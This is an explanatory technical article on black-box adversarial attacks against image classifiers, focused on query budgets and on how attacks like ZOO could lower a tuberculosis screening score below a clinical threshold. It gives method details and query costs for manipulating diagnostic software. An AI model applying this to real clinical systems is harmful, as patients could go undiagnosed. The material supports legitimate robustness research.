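# Zeroth-order black-box attacks on medical image classifiers and the query budget

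## What the attacker sees and how queries are counted

A medical image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes in a scan or photograph and returns scores for one or more diagnoses. Small, deliberate changes to the image can alter those scores while the picture looks much the same to a clinician. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot read the network's internal numbers and sees only its outputs. The attacker submits an altered copy of the image, notes the output, and alters the copy again. This is a form of zeroth-order optimisation, which uses the values of a function but not its computed derivatives. A query is one image submitted to the model under attack, together with the output it returns. The query budget is the largest number of queries the attacker is able or allowed to make in one attack, and the danger to a hospital depends heavily on how many an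 attack needs. Research on attacks against chest X-ray software remains comparatively limited, according to *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), though the comparative evaluations that exist consistently find the classifiers vulnerable.

### From a radiograph to a label

*AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis* describes JF CXR-1, tuberculosis screening software that China's medical regulator approved in 2022. The software converts the radiograph to 8-bit grey values, evens out the contrast, crops the image to 1024×1024 pixels and passes it to a neural network. The network returns a heatmap of the suspicious region and a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores indicating a greater likelihood of active tuberculosis. The manufacturer's manual requires further diagnostic work for any score above 0.35. If an attacker lowers a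 patient's score from 0.41 to 0.34, the manual no longer requires that work, even though the score has changed very little.

Clinics set the threshold differently. *Implementing AI-enabled chest X-ray for community-based integrated screening* used 0.50, the default for a rival product, qXR, while some screening programmes have since moved to 0.30. An earlier study in rural Nigeria compared the two values. At 0.50, the software flagged 89.4% of people with confirmed tuberculosis and cleared 62.8% of those without it. At 0.30, it cleared only 29.8% of people without the disease, and the number of laboratory tests rose from 435 to 738. A radiograph that scores 0.45 is therefore negative at a threshold of 0.50 and positive at 0.30, so the effort an attacker needs to flip the result also differs.

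Many products check an image for several diseases at once. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, as *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* describes it, gives each of ten findings a score from 0 to 100 and a map of its location. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Tsai, Lin and Lee, 2023) distinguishes such multi-label classifiers, which compare every score with a threshold, from multiclass classifiers, whose probabilities sum to 1 and whose highest probability decides the label. Segmentation models return a mask, which assigns each pixel to a structure, such as a skin lesion, or to the background.

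### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, whereas a targeted attack must produce a class the attacker has chosen. For a yes-or-no tuberculosis label, the two are equivalent. They differ on ImageNet, which contains everyday photographs in 1,000 classes and is the source of most published query counts.

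"Slightly" is usually defined by a perturbation bound, which is the largest change the attack may make to the image, measured by a norm. Suppose an image has four pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack changes them by 0.03, −0.04, 0 and 0. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any pixel, here 0.04. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.

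L-infinity and L2 bounds scale very differently with image size. An L-infinity bound of 0.05 lets every pixel move by about 13 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image, whatever the image's size. If every pixel of a grey 224×224 image moves by 0.05, the L2 norm of the change is 11.2; for a 1024×1024 radiograph, it is 51.2. An L2 bound of 5, common in work on ImageNet, would allow a uniform change of 0.022 per pixel in the smaller image and less than 0.005 in the larger one. A contrast adjustment during preprocessing, like the one in JF CXR-1, can also enlarge or shrink the change before it reaches the network.

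Some attacks limit the altered area instead. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) paints thin coloured rectangles over roughly 1 or 2% of the image, leaving visible marks.

### The gradient, and why a black-box attacker lacks it

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network, including its weights (the numbers set during training), and can therefore compute the gradient. For an image, the gradient is a list with one entry per pixel, each giving the rate at which the score rises or falls as that pixel brightens. An attacker with this list knows which way to change every pixel at once. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute the gradient, works backwards through the network's layers and produces the whole list in a single pass, but it requires the weights.

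An attacker who sees only the model's scores can still estimate the gradient one entry at a time. Suppose that brightening a single pixel by 0.01 raises the tuberculosis score from 0.4100 to 0.4103, and darkening it by 0.01 from its original value lowers the score to 0.4098. The difference of 0.0005 over a brightness range of 0.02 gives a slope of 0.025 for that pixel, using two queries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculate in *ZOO* that one full gradient for a 299×299 colour image, which has 268,203 separate values, takes 536,406 queries, and that a targeted attack may need hundreds of steps. Similarly, one gradient takes 100,352 queries for a grey 224×224 image and 2,097,152 for a 1024×1024 radiograph.

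The number of queries an attack needs depends mainly on the search dimension, the number of independent quantities the attacker varies. The search dimension need not equal the number of pixels, and most reductions in query counts since 2017 come from making it smaller or searching the space more efficiently.

### What comes back from a query

Attackers differ in how much of the model's output they see. An attacker who sees all the class probabilities can run a score-based attack, in which even a tiny shift in the score shows whether the last change to the image helped. An attacker who sees only the predicted class must run a label-only attack, in which most changes to the image leave that class unchanged. Much of the literature, including *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), calls this attack *decision-based*. In the worst case for the attacker,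 which Chen and colleagues call the "no-box" setting, they see no output. They must then attack a model of their own, called a surrogate, and hope that the resulting image also fools the target.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured how query counts and success rates change when the attacker sees less of the classifier's output. They ran targeted attacks on Inception v3, a standard ImageNet network, with an L-infinity bound of 0.05 throughout. When the attacker saw all class probabilities, the median attack took 11,550 queries and 99.2% succeeded. With only the top class and its probability, the median rose to 49,624 queries and the success rate fell to 93.6%. With only the top label, the median was 2.7 million queries and the success rate was 90%, on a smaller sample of 100 images.

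Methods have improved since then at every level, but a gap remains. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that the strongest score-based attacks need dozens of queries where label-only attacks need thousands. Seeing more of the model's output does not always help the attacker. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, adapted a strong score-based method to the case where only the top probability is visible. Over a budget of 100,000 queries, it mostly did worse than a label-only attack that ignored the probability.

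Clinical products do not always fit one level of access. hChestXR, a system in routine use at the study hospital in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, scores eight findings from 1 to 100 and treats anything above 50 as positive, but the researchers could not obtain scores of 50 or below. If an attacker faced the same restriction, the level of access would depend on the direction of the attack. An attacker trying to hide a real pneumothorax could watch its score fall to the threshold, but one trying to plant a false pneumothorax on a clean radiograph would see no score until the attack had worked. The triage version of Lunit's software provides even less information. According to the intended-use text that Innolitics reproduces, it gives an output for the whole case, for ordering the radiologist's worklist, and does not direct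 attention to any part of the image.

### How authors count

Gupta and colleagues follow the normal practice of counting every forward pass of the model on an image as one query. As *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) notes, an attack may query the model several times in one iteration to produce a new candidate image. A paper that reports only iterations can therefore understate the number of queries.

Papers normally report the mean and median number of queries and the attack success rate, as *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) does for 29 query-based attacks. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack changes the model's output as intended. Normally, only images that the model classified correctly before the attack are included.

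The mean and median number of queries can differ widely. Zheng and colleagues found that the number varied greatly between images and was highest for those far from the decision boundary, the surface at which the predicted class changes. In *Square Attack* (2019), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues alter random square patches and keep the changes that help. Their successful attacks on Inception v3 took 197 queries on average, but the median was 24. On VGG-16-BN the median was 1, so the opening pattern of stripes was enough for at least half of those images. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) treats the median as more representative for such skewed distributions. That is reasonable for a typical image, but an attacker who wants to alter a thousand images needs about a thousand times the mean number of queries.

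How failed attacks are counted matters more than either choice. Andriushchenko and colleagues compute their query statistics from successful attacks only, and they show how this can mislead. Under an L2 bound of 5 on Inception v3, their Square Attack averaged 352 queries on the images where every attack in the comparison succeeded, while SimBA-DCT, a method from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, averaged 647. When each attack was averaged over all its own successes, the order reversed, with 1,100 queries for Square Attack and 651 for SimBA-DCT. SimBA-DCT had failed on 35.5% of the images, against 7.1% for Square Attack, so its average left out more of the harder images.

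Other authors count each failed attack as using the full query budget, so the average depends on the budget the experimenter chose. In a comparison that Gupta and colleagues reproduce, raising the budget from 5,000 to 10,000 queries increased the success rate of TPA, an older patch attack, from 38% to 51% of images, but also increased its average from 3,519 to 5,705 queries. The 49% of images on which TPA still failed at the higher budget account for 4,900 of those 5,705 queries. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) points out that, under this rule, the median equals the budget once fewer than half of the attacks succeed.

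The task also varies from paper to paper. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) ran one untargeted attack on Inception v3 at several L-infinity bounds. Tightening the bound from 0.05 to 0.01 cut the success rate from 98.5% to 81.3% and raised the mean from 722 queries to 2,141 and the median from 237 to 1,249. At the looser bound, a targeted version averaged 7,485 queries, with a budget of 100,000 instead of 10,000. A query count from 1,000-class photographs may therefore be too high or too low for a two-class radiograph classifier, and a difference in image size can also raise or lower the count.

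An invented example shows how much room this leaves. An attacker tries to make a classifier label ten tuberculosis-positive radiographs as negative, with a budget of 10,000 queries for each. Eight attempts succeed, after 40, 60, 80, 100, 120, 200, 1,400 and 6,000 queries, and two fail. The right-hand column shows the results of the same attack when each attempt is stopped at 1,000 queries.

| Statistic | Budget of 10,000 | Budget of 1,000 |
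|---|---|---|
| Radiographs with a changed label | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Mean queries, successes only | 1,000 | 100 |
| Median queries, successes only | 110 | 90 |
| Mean queries, failures charged at the budget | 2,800 | 460 |
| Median queries, failures charged at the budget | 160 | 160 |
| All queries spent, per changed label | 3,500 | 767 |

An author could truthfully report either 90 or 3,500 queries for this attack. Real comparisons are more complicated because some attacks run differently depending on the query budget. Square Attack shrinks its squares on a schedule scaled to the number of queries allowed, so a run with a small budget differs from the beginning of a run with a large one.

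For an attacker with one patient's image and a fixed query allowance, the useful figure is the success rate at that allowance. In the invented case, it is four in ten at 100 queries and six in ten at 500. *GRAPE* (2026) plots this rate against the query budget because time or fees may limit the number of queries. The curve omits the computation spent on a surrogate model, which the most query-efficient attacks in *BlackboxBench* rely on. It also counts every query equally. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) drop that assumption and propose attacks that minimise total cost when some queries cost more than others. Fees alone may not deter an attacker. At the prices Ilyas and colleagues quoted in 2018 for one commercial image service, a million queries cost about $2,400.

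## ZOO against an ImageNet classifier

Before 2017, an attacker without a model's weights usually relied on a surrogate model. Chen and colleagues' attack, ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), instead estimates slopes from the target's own scores, as in the single-pixel example above, and uses them to alter the image gradually. It worked against Inception v3, a network with 268,203 inputs, and became the baseline for evaluating later attacks.

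### The loss function

ZOO borrows its objective from a white-box attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner described in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). Starting from an image x₀, the attacker looks for an image x that makes the following sum as small as possible, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1:

‖x − x₀‖² + c · f(x)

The first term is the squared L2 norm of the change. The second is a loss f(x), multiplied by a constant c, that falls as the model comes closer to the mistake the attacker wants. Increasing c gives more weight to a successful attack and less to keeping the change inconspicuous. The perturbation has no fixed bound, but a larger one adds more to the sum.

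For a targeted attack on class t, the loss is

f(x) = max( log Fᵣ(x) − log Fₜ(x), −κ )

where F is the probability that the model returns and r is the most probable class other than t. The margin κ forces the target to win by a set amount; Chen and colleagues set it to zero when attacking the target model directly. The loss then measures how far the target class trails its strongest rival, and it reaches zero when the two draw level. It cannot fall any further, which makes it a hinge loss, and from then on the attacker can only improve the sum by shrinking the change. In an untargeted attack, the original class takes the place of r and the best of the remaining classes takes the place of t.

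The logarithm matters because trained networks often put nearly all the probability on one class. In the hardest example that Chen and colleagues tried, Inception v3 gave 97.0% to "bagel" and 0.0006% to "grand piano", the target. If a small change to the image doubled the piano's probability and left the bagel's unchanged, the difference between the probabilities would fall only from 0.969994 to 0.969988, but the difference between their natural logarithms would fall from 12.0 to 11.3.

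The logarithm also recovers something that a black-box attacker seems to lack. Carlini and Wagner built their loss on the logits, the raw class scores that a network computes just before it converts them to probabilities. If Zᵢ is the logit of class i, the network returns Fᵢ = exp(Zᵢ)/S, where S is the sum of exp(Zⱼ) over all classes j. Taking logarithms gives log Fᵢ = Zᵢ − log S. Since log S is the same for every class, it cancels in a difference:

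log Fᵢ − log Fⱼ = Zᵢ − Zⱼ

For example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The logarithms of the first two probabilities differ by 2, just as the first two logits do. If the model does not round its probabilities, ZOO's loss is therefore the same function as the white-box loss, and the attacker lacks only its gradient.

The loss needs little adaptation for a diagnostic model with a single score. If the score p comes from a standard logistic output, log p − log(1 − p) recovers the logit. To lower a tuberculosis score from 0.41 to a threshold of 0.35, an attacker has to reduce the logit by about 0.26, compared with 12.0 for the bagel. The same pixel changes can shift the logits more in some networks than in others, so these distances do not convert directly into query counts.

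### From slopes to steps

ZOO estimates the slope of the loss at coordinate i by shifting that coordinate up and down by a small amount h:

slope ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ is an image with a 1 at coordinate i and 0 everywhere else. The formula is the symmetric difference quotient, whose error shrinks in proportion to h², compared with h for a one-sided estimate. Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001 in all their experiments. The distance term in the objective requires no queries, since the attacker has both images.

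With a third score, taken at x itself, the attack can also estimate the curvature. This score is the same for every coordinate, so it adds only one query per iteration. Chen and colleagues used the curvature in a variant based on Newton's method, but the variant usually took longer and changed the images more.

Estimating a full gradient for Inception v3 takes more than half a million queries, so ZOO uses coordinate descent instead. In each iteration, it picks 128 coordinates, estimates their slopes with 256 queries, and updates only those coordinates.

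The size of each move follows ADAM, a rule that engineers widely use to train neural networks. For every coordinate, the attacker's program stores a running average M of the slopes found so far and a running average v of their squares. When it visits the coordinate and finds a slope g, it updates them:

M ← 0.9M + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first, so the program divides M by 1 − 0.9ᵀ and v by 1 − 0.999ᵀ, where T is the number of visits to that coordinate. It then adds −η · M/(√v + 10⁻⁸) to the coordinate, using the corrected values. The step size η was 0.002 for Inception v3.

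Suppose the first slope at some coordinate is 0.025. The corrected M and the corrected √v are both 0.025, so their ratio is 1 and the coordinate moves down by 0.002. A slope of 0.25 would have produced the same move. If the second visit gives −0.025, the corrected M shrinks to −0.0013 and the coordinate moves back by only 0.0001. The rule takes full steps where successive slopes agree and tiny ones where they conflict. Only the sign of the slope matters for the first step, which fits Chen and colleagues' observation that a well-known white-box attack finds adversarial images using only the signs of the gradient, so a rough estimate is usually good enough.

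### Fewer coordinates, and better ones

At 128 coordinates per iteration, ZOO would need about 2,100 iterations to update every input coordinate of Inception v3 once. Chen and colleagues reduced this workload in three ways.

ZOO first reduces the number of values it has to search over. The attacker varies a 32×32 colour noise image, which has only 3,072 values, and enlarges it to 299×299 by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours. The attacker then adds the enlarged noise to the photograph, which keeps its full resolution. One pass over all 3,072 values takes 24 iterations, or 6,144 queries. However, the attacker can no longer produce fine patterns, and for some images there may be no coarse pattern that fools the classifier.

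For those images, ZOO enlarges the search space in stages, which the paper calls a hierarchical attack. The attacker starts with 32×32 noise and, when progress slows, enlarges it to 64×64 (12,288 values) and later to 128×128 (49,152 values). The early stages use few queries and settle the broad pattern, which the later stages refine.

ZOO then uses importance sampling to choose which of these values to try first. Pixels near the main object usually matter more than those in the corners, and the attacker can locate them from the noise. ZOO divides the image into 8×8 regions, finds the largest change so far in each, and picks coordinates more often from regions where that change is large. In the bagel attack, the 32×32 noise was strongest in certain parts of the bagel, particularly in the red channel, and this guided the search at 64×64. Chen and colleagues did not use importance sampling at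 the 32×32 stage, where the space is small enough to search evenly.

### What the attacks cost

On small images, ZOO came close to the white-box attack. Its targeted version succeeded in 98.9% of attempts on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 96.8% on CIFAR-10 (32×32 colour photographs in ten classes). It changed the images about as little as Carlini and Wagner's method did. Surrogate attacks succeeded in at most 26.7% of attempts on MNIST and 11.5% on CIFAR-10, even though the surrogate had the same architecture as the target.

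How ZOO weighs success against distortion affects the number of queries even on these small images. In *AutoZOOM*, Tu, Ting and colleagues (2018) reran ZOO on MNIST with different starting values for the weight that corresponds to c. Raising the starting value from 0.1 to 10 cut the mean number of queries before the first success from 35,738 to 13,325 but made the changes to the digits larger.

For the untargeted test on Inception v3, Chen and colleagues used 150 photographs of at least 299×299 pixels and skipped any that the network already misclassified. They searched only the 32×32 space, fixed c at 10 because tuning it took too much computation, and stopped each attack after 1,500 iterations. The example commands in their published code, IBM's *ZOO-Attack*, use the same settings. ZOO changed the label of 88.9% of the images. No whole number out of 150 gives that percentage, so the denominator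 probably excluded the skipped images. The white-box attack succeeded on every image with a much smaller change, averaging an L2 norm of 0.37 against 1.20 for ZOO.

A full run of 1,500 iterations takes 1,500 × 128 × 2 = 384,000 queries. With the smaller search dimension, this is enough to update each of the 3,072 noise values 62 times on average, whereas estimating a single gradient over all the pixels would take more queries than the entire run.

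Chen and colleagues chose the bagel image as a hard case because the untargeted attack had failed on it, and they chose "grand piano" as the target class because the network gave it such a low probability. They enlarged the noise to 64×64 at iteration 2,000 and to 128×128 at iteration 10,000. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries, and they continued it to 20,000 iterations to reduce the distortion.

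They then repeated the attack with one technique removed at a time. It failed without the staged enlargement. Without importance sampling, it needed 2,176 more iterations, or about 557,000 more queries. Clearing ADAM's stored averages after the first success helped slightly, lowering the final L2 norm from 3.48 to 3.43. By then the aim was to make the change to the image smaller, but the stored averages still pushed the image towards the piano class.

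Chen and colleagues report iterations rather than queries, so the query totals below are products of their settings. Checking the current image with one extra query per iteration would add 0.4% to the attack totals.

| Task on Inception v3 | Calculation | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient over all inputs | 268,203 × 2 | 536,406 |
| One gradient over 32×32 colour noise | 3,072 × 2 | 6,144 |
| Untargeted attack, full run | 1,500 × 128 × 2 | 384,000 |
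| Bagel to grand piano, first success | 15,227 × 128 × 2 | 3,898,112 |
| The same without importance sampling | 17,403 × 128 × 2 | 4,455,168 |
| Bagel to grand piano, full run | 20,000 × 128 × 2 | 5,120,000 |

The attack on the bagel image barely succeeded, ending with "grand piano" as the top class at a probability slightly above 0.6% and "bagel" close behind. With κ at zero, the attack gains nothing by widening the lead. A class can win with such a low probability in a 1,000-class network, but the winner in a two-class network always has at least half. An attack on a medical product with its own threshold would need a different stopping point.

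The figure of 384,000 is the query budget, and 3.9 million comes from one image, so neither is an average. Two later groups measured averages for ZOO on Inception v3, and their averages for targeted attacks differ by a factor of eleven. Tu and colleagues attacked 50 images with randomly chosen targets and a limit of 20,000 iterations. ZOO succeeded on 76% of them, after 2,226,405 queries on average. If that average covers only the successes, counting each failure at the full 5.12 million queries would raise it to about 2.9 million.

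Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, recorded an average of only 203,683 queries for targeted attacks, with 69% success on 100 images. They made the task easier by choosing the network's eleventh most probable class as the target. They also stopped each attack after 30 minutes, so the average leaves out the longest searches. Their untargeted attacks succeeded on 89% of images, almost the same as in the original paper, and averaged 85,368 queries. ZOO therefore often finds an untargeted adversarial image with far fewer than 384,000 queries, although an attacker cannot know in advance which images will need more.

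Chen and colleagues completed an untargeted run in about 20 minutes on their own graphics card, which works out to 320 queries per second. At one query per second, a full untargeted run would take four and a half days, and the bagel attack 45 days to succeed. Later methods need far fewer queries. In *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025), an untargeted attack on one ImageNet network averaged 417 queries.

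### Probes smaller than one grey level

ZOO's experiments passed decimal numbers straight to the network. Clinical software normally receives an image file, and an ordinary greyscale file stores each pixel as a whole number of grey levels. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an 8-bit file has steps of 1/255, or about 0.0039. ZOO's probe of 0.0001 is only 0.026 of a step. (ZOO's version of Inception v3 uses a scale from −0.5 to 0.5, according to Bu and colleagues, so the step is the same size there.)

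Every pixel of an 8-bit original starts exactly on a grey level. If the attacker raises or lowers one pixel by 0.0001, ZOO's published probe size, rounding restores the original value when the file is saved. Both probe files are therefore identical to the original, so the classifier gives them the same score and the estimated slope is zero. ADAM then leaves that pixel unchanged, and the same happens at every other pixel. ZOO could use its whole query budget on an interface that takes 8-bit files without ever changing the image.

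| File | One grey level | Probe of 0.0001, in grey levels | Change after saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1/255 ≈ 0.0039 | 0.026 | none |
| 12-bit | 1/4095 ≈ 0.00024 | 0.41 | none |
| 16-bit | 1/65535 ≈ 0.000015 | 6.6 | 7 levels |

A 16-bit file preserves the probe, but the software may discard it later. JF CXR-1, the tuberculosis program described above, converts each radiograph to 8-bit values before passing it to its network. The conversion would erase most probes this small, except where a pixel happens to lie so close to a rounding boundary that the probe pushes it across.

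The attacker could use a larger probe. One level of an 8-bit file is 39 times ZOO's h, and the estimate's error grows with the square of h, so the error could be about 1,500 times greater. The attack may still work, because ADAM relies more on the sign of the slope than on its size. In *FP-ZOO*, Seo and Jeon (2025) used a probe of 0.01 on ImageNet, which is 2.6 levels of an 8-bit image and would remain after the image is saved. They chose it because small probes worked less well on large images, not because of file formats.

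Rounding the finished image to whole grey levels can also undo the attack. Carlini and Wagner had already warned that their attack made changes small enough for rounding to matter, and they rounded their images before counting successes. If ZOO's L2 norm of 1.20 is spread evenly over 268,203 values, each value moves by 0.0023, or about 0.6 of a grey level. Rounding can move a value by nearly as much, up to half a level.

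Bu and colleagues let ZOO query Inception v3 with unrounded pixel values, then converted its successful images to whole grey levels and tested them again. The untargeted success rate fell from 89% to 5%, and the targeted rate fell from 69% to 5%. In a separate test, ZOO found no adversarial images with the margin κ set to 15 or 30, although a wider margin might be expected to protect images from the conversion by making the target class win by more. The 88.9% success rate in the original paper therefore applies to a network that accepts arbitrary decimals, and the rate against one that accepts only 8-bit files could be far lower.

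This weakness is specific to ZOO's method and does not protect 8-bit systems in general. Bu and colleagues also built an attack that searches directly among whole grey levels, with an L-infinity bound of 10 levels. Its untargeted form succeeded on 99% of the same images, with an average of 4,746 queries.

### FP-ZOO and its missing query counts

Seo and Jeon object to ZOO's smaller search dimension for a different reason. They argue that ZOO's success on large images depends more on resizing the noise than on the search, and that resizing conflicts with keeping the change invisible. Their alternative, FP-ZOO, works at full resolution. For example, it might cut a 224×224 image into 64 patches of 28×28 pixels, then pick 16 patches in each iteration and 8 random coordinates from each. This again gives 128 coordinates, which it updates with slope estimates and ADAM, as ZOO does.

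FP-ZOO chooses each patch with a probability proportional to the largest change so far in any of its pixels. Untouched patches have a probability of zero, so on its own this rule would keep returning to the patches it picked first. In the main experiments, the program therefore ignored the probabilities in one iteration out of ten and chose patches at random.

Seo and Jeon tested the attack on three networks with 100 ImageNet images. They compared it with ZOO and SimBA, the method from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, which makes small random changes and keeps those that move the score in the right direction. The table shows the success rates.

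| Network | FP-ZOO, untargeted | ZOO, untargeted | SimBA, untargeted | FP-ZOO, targeted | ZOO, targeted | SimBA, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 97% | 95% | 100% | 10% | 11% | 74% |
| Inception v3 | 79% | 76% | 92% | 2% | 2% | 55% |
| DenseNet-121 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 20% | 82% |

The abstract gives an untargeted success rate of 97–100%, which leaves out the 79% on Inception v3. FP-ZOO succeeds on only two or three more images out of 100 than ZOO, too few to establish that it succeeds more often. Seo and Jeon also switched off ZOO's resizing for the comparison, so the ZOO in their table searches the full pixel space rather than the smaller space that Chen and colleagues relied on for Inception v3.

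Both slope-based attacks did badly in targeted attacks, where the classifier must output a particular class. Seo and Jeon attribute FP-ZOO's weakness to its random choice of coordinates within a patch, because many of the changed pixels contribute nothing and a targeted attack needs more precise changes. On the smaller CIFAR images, FP-ZOO's targeted success rate was below ZOO's in three of four tests, for example 55% against 73% on one CIFAR-100 network. Seo and Jeon suggest choosing the coordinates within each patch by their effect on the loss, but leave this for future work.

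*FP-ZOO* also has a column for the average number of queries, but the figures cannot be counts of images submitted to the model. One CIFAR-100 entry is 11.6, although a single iteration with those settings evaluates the model 512 times. The column seems to come from running times, because each of the six ImageNet entries for ZOO is exactly 30 times FP-ZOO's running time in seconds on the same task. For example, FP-ZOO took 16.62 seconds for an untargeted attack on ResNet-50, and the entry for ZOO is 498.6. FP-ZOO's own entry for that task is 551, which would correspond to about 141,000 queries if it were a number of iterations, but the paper does not describe it that way.

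The running times are more informative, but they measure work on the attacker's own computer rather than queries. FP-ZOO took 16.6 seconds and used about 30% of the graphics card's memory, while ZOO took 27.5 seconds and used about 70%. In targeted attacks on the same network, FP-ZOO was slightly slower, at 212 seconds against 201. With 128 coordinates per iteration, both methods still need 256 queries per step. Seo and Jeon acknowledge that they did not test the attack with a restricted number of queries, so their results give no query budget to compare with a hospital's rate limit.

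## How later methods cut the number of queries

In each iteration, ZOO changes only the few coordinates whose slopes it has just measured. From 2018 onwards, researchers found that an attacker can change the whole image after a few queries, even when the chosen direction is mostly wrong. They then found attacks that don't need slopes.

### Probing with random patterns

Instead of brightening one pixel, the attacker can add a faint pattern of random noise u to the whole image and see how the loss responds:

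slope along u ≈ [f(x + βu) − f(x)] / β

Here β is a small number that sets the strength of the pattern. Multiplying the pattern by its slope gives a crude estimate of the gradient. The attacker repeats this with q patterns and averages the results:

estimate = (1/q) · Σ slopeⱼ · uⱼ

AutoZOOM, the attack by Tu and colleagues, uses this form, which takes q + 1 queries because it computes f(x) once and reuses it for all q patterns. Ilyas and colleagues instead query the image with each pattern added and with it subtracted, which takes 2q queries. They call their method NES, after the natural evolution strategies it comes from.

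To see how good the estimate is, let g be the true gradient, with d entries, and suppose that the patterns have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another in a random orientation. Each probe measures g·uⱼ, so adding up the terms (g·uⱼ)uⱼ gives the part of g that lies in the probed directions. Call this part ĝ. (Averaging changes its length but not its direction.) By Pythagoras, its squared length is the sum of the q squared slopes. Probing all d directions would recover the full squared length of g, and in a random orientation each direction contributes 1/d of it on average. The squared length of ĝ is therefore about q/d of the squared length of g. Since ĝ is a projection of g, the cosine of the angle between them equals the ratio of their lengths:

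cosine ≈ √(q/d)

A cosine of 1 means a perfect direction and 0 a useless one. With 100 patterns, the typical cosine is 0.026 for a 224×224 colour image, where d = 150,528, and 0.18 for a search space of 3,072 values. Independent noise patterns are nearly at right angles to each other when q is much smaller than d.

Single pixels are also at right angles to one another, so 100 randomly chosen pixels give the same average of q/d. Random patterns save queries because the attacker can change the whole image without first measuring most of the gradient, not because each probe reveals more of it.

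### Why a poor estimate is enough

Suppose the loss is nearly linear over the short distances involved, and the shortest change that flips the label has an L2 norm of r. An attacker whose change has cosine c with the gradient needs a longer change, of norm r/c. If the perturbation bound allows a norm of s, a cosine of r/s is enough. Combining this with the square-root rule gives the number of directions the attacker has to probe:

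q ≈ d · (r/s)²

For Inception v3, d is 268,203, and the white-box attack in the ZOO experiments needed changes with an average L2 norm of 0.37. Under an L2 bound of 5, the formula gives about 1,470 directions. Under an L-infinity bound of 0.05, changing every value by the full amount gives an L2 norm of 0.05 × √268,203 = 25.9, and the formula gives only 55 directions. These estimates are rough because real losses curve and images differ, but they are on the right scale. Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries under the first bound and 197 under the second.

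The attacker can take a small step after each probe instead of probing all these directions first. This works because the useful parts of the steps add up, while the errors mostly point in unrelated directions.

Under an L-infinity bound ε, the dimension cancels out and q ≈ (r/ε)², so a larger radiograph does not necessarily need more queries if r stays the same. Halving the bound should quadruple the number of directions. Measured increases can be smaller. In the combinatorial attack on Inception v3 described earlier, a bound five times tighter raised the median query count about fivefold, not 25-fold, but also made more attacks fail.

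### What the convergence theorems say

Mathematicians have proved how the speed of convergence depends on the dimension, d, for convex functions, which have no local minima worse than the global one. *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (Nesterov and Spokoiny, 2017) shows that probing random Gaussian directions usually takes at most d times as many iterations as using the gradient, provided the function or its gradient changes at a limited rate. *Optimal Rates for Zero-Order Convex Optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2015) studies methods that obtain two function values per iteration. After a given number of iterations, the error is at most about √d times larger than with stochastic gradients, and no such method can do much better in the worst case.

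Tu and colleagues summarise the convex result as an error of order √(d/T) after T iterations, so doubling the dimension d doubles the iterations needed for the same error. Guarantees are weaker for non-convex functions such as a neural network's loss. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that random search on a smooth function eventually reaches points where the gradient is small. Their bound depends on how well a typical update lines up with the gradient. For uniformly random directions, the average alignment is about 0.8/√d, so the bound is again of order √(d/T). However, a small gradient does not guarantee a wrong label, and the square-shaped updates in their L-infinity attack do not directly meet the theorem's assumptions.

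An attacker needs fewer queries if the score depends on only a few directions, a property called low effective dimension. If the attacker knows k such directions, they can probe only those, and k replaces d in the formulas. Otherwise they can still make progress, because changes in the other directions barely affect the score, but those changes use up the perturbation bound.

In practice the attacker guesses a subspace, such as smooth patterns, and the shortest adversarial change inside it is longer than r. Reducing d from 268,203 to 3,072 divides it by 87, so by the formula above, this saves queries as long as the shortest change grows by a factor of less than √87, or about 9.3. *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2020) instead uses the directions to which part of a surrogate network responds most strongly. This can work better than a fixed set of smooth patterns if the surrogate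 is similar enough to the target.

### NES, and a test on a commercial service

Ilyas and colleagues estimated each gradient from 50 noisy copies of the image, made from 25 noise patterns and their negatives. By the square-root rule, such an estimate has a cosine of about 0.01 with the true gradient on Inception v3. They used only the sign of the estimate for each pixel, moved the pixel by 0.01 at each step, and kept it within 0.05 of its original value. The median targeted attack took about 11,600 queries, or some 230 steps of 50 queries each. They said their attack needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks, but they did not compare it directly with ZOO because ZOO minimises the L2 norm and their attack bounds the L-infinity norm.

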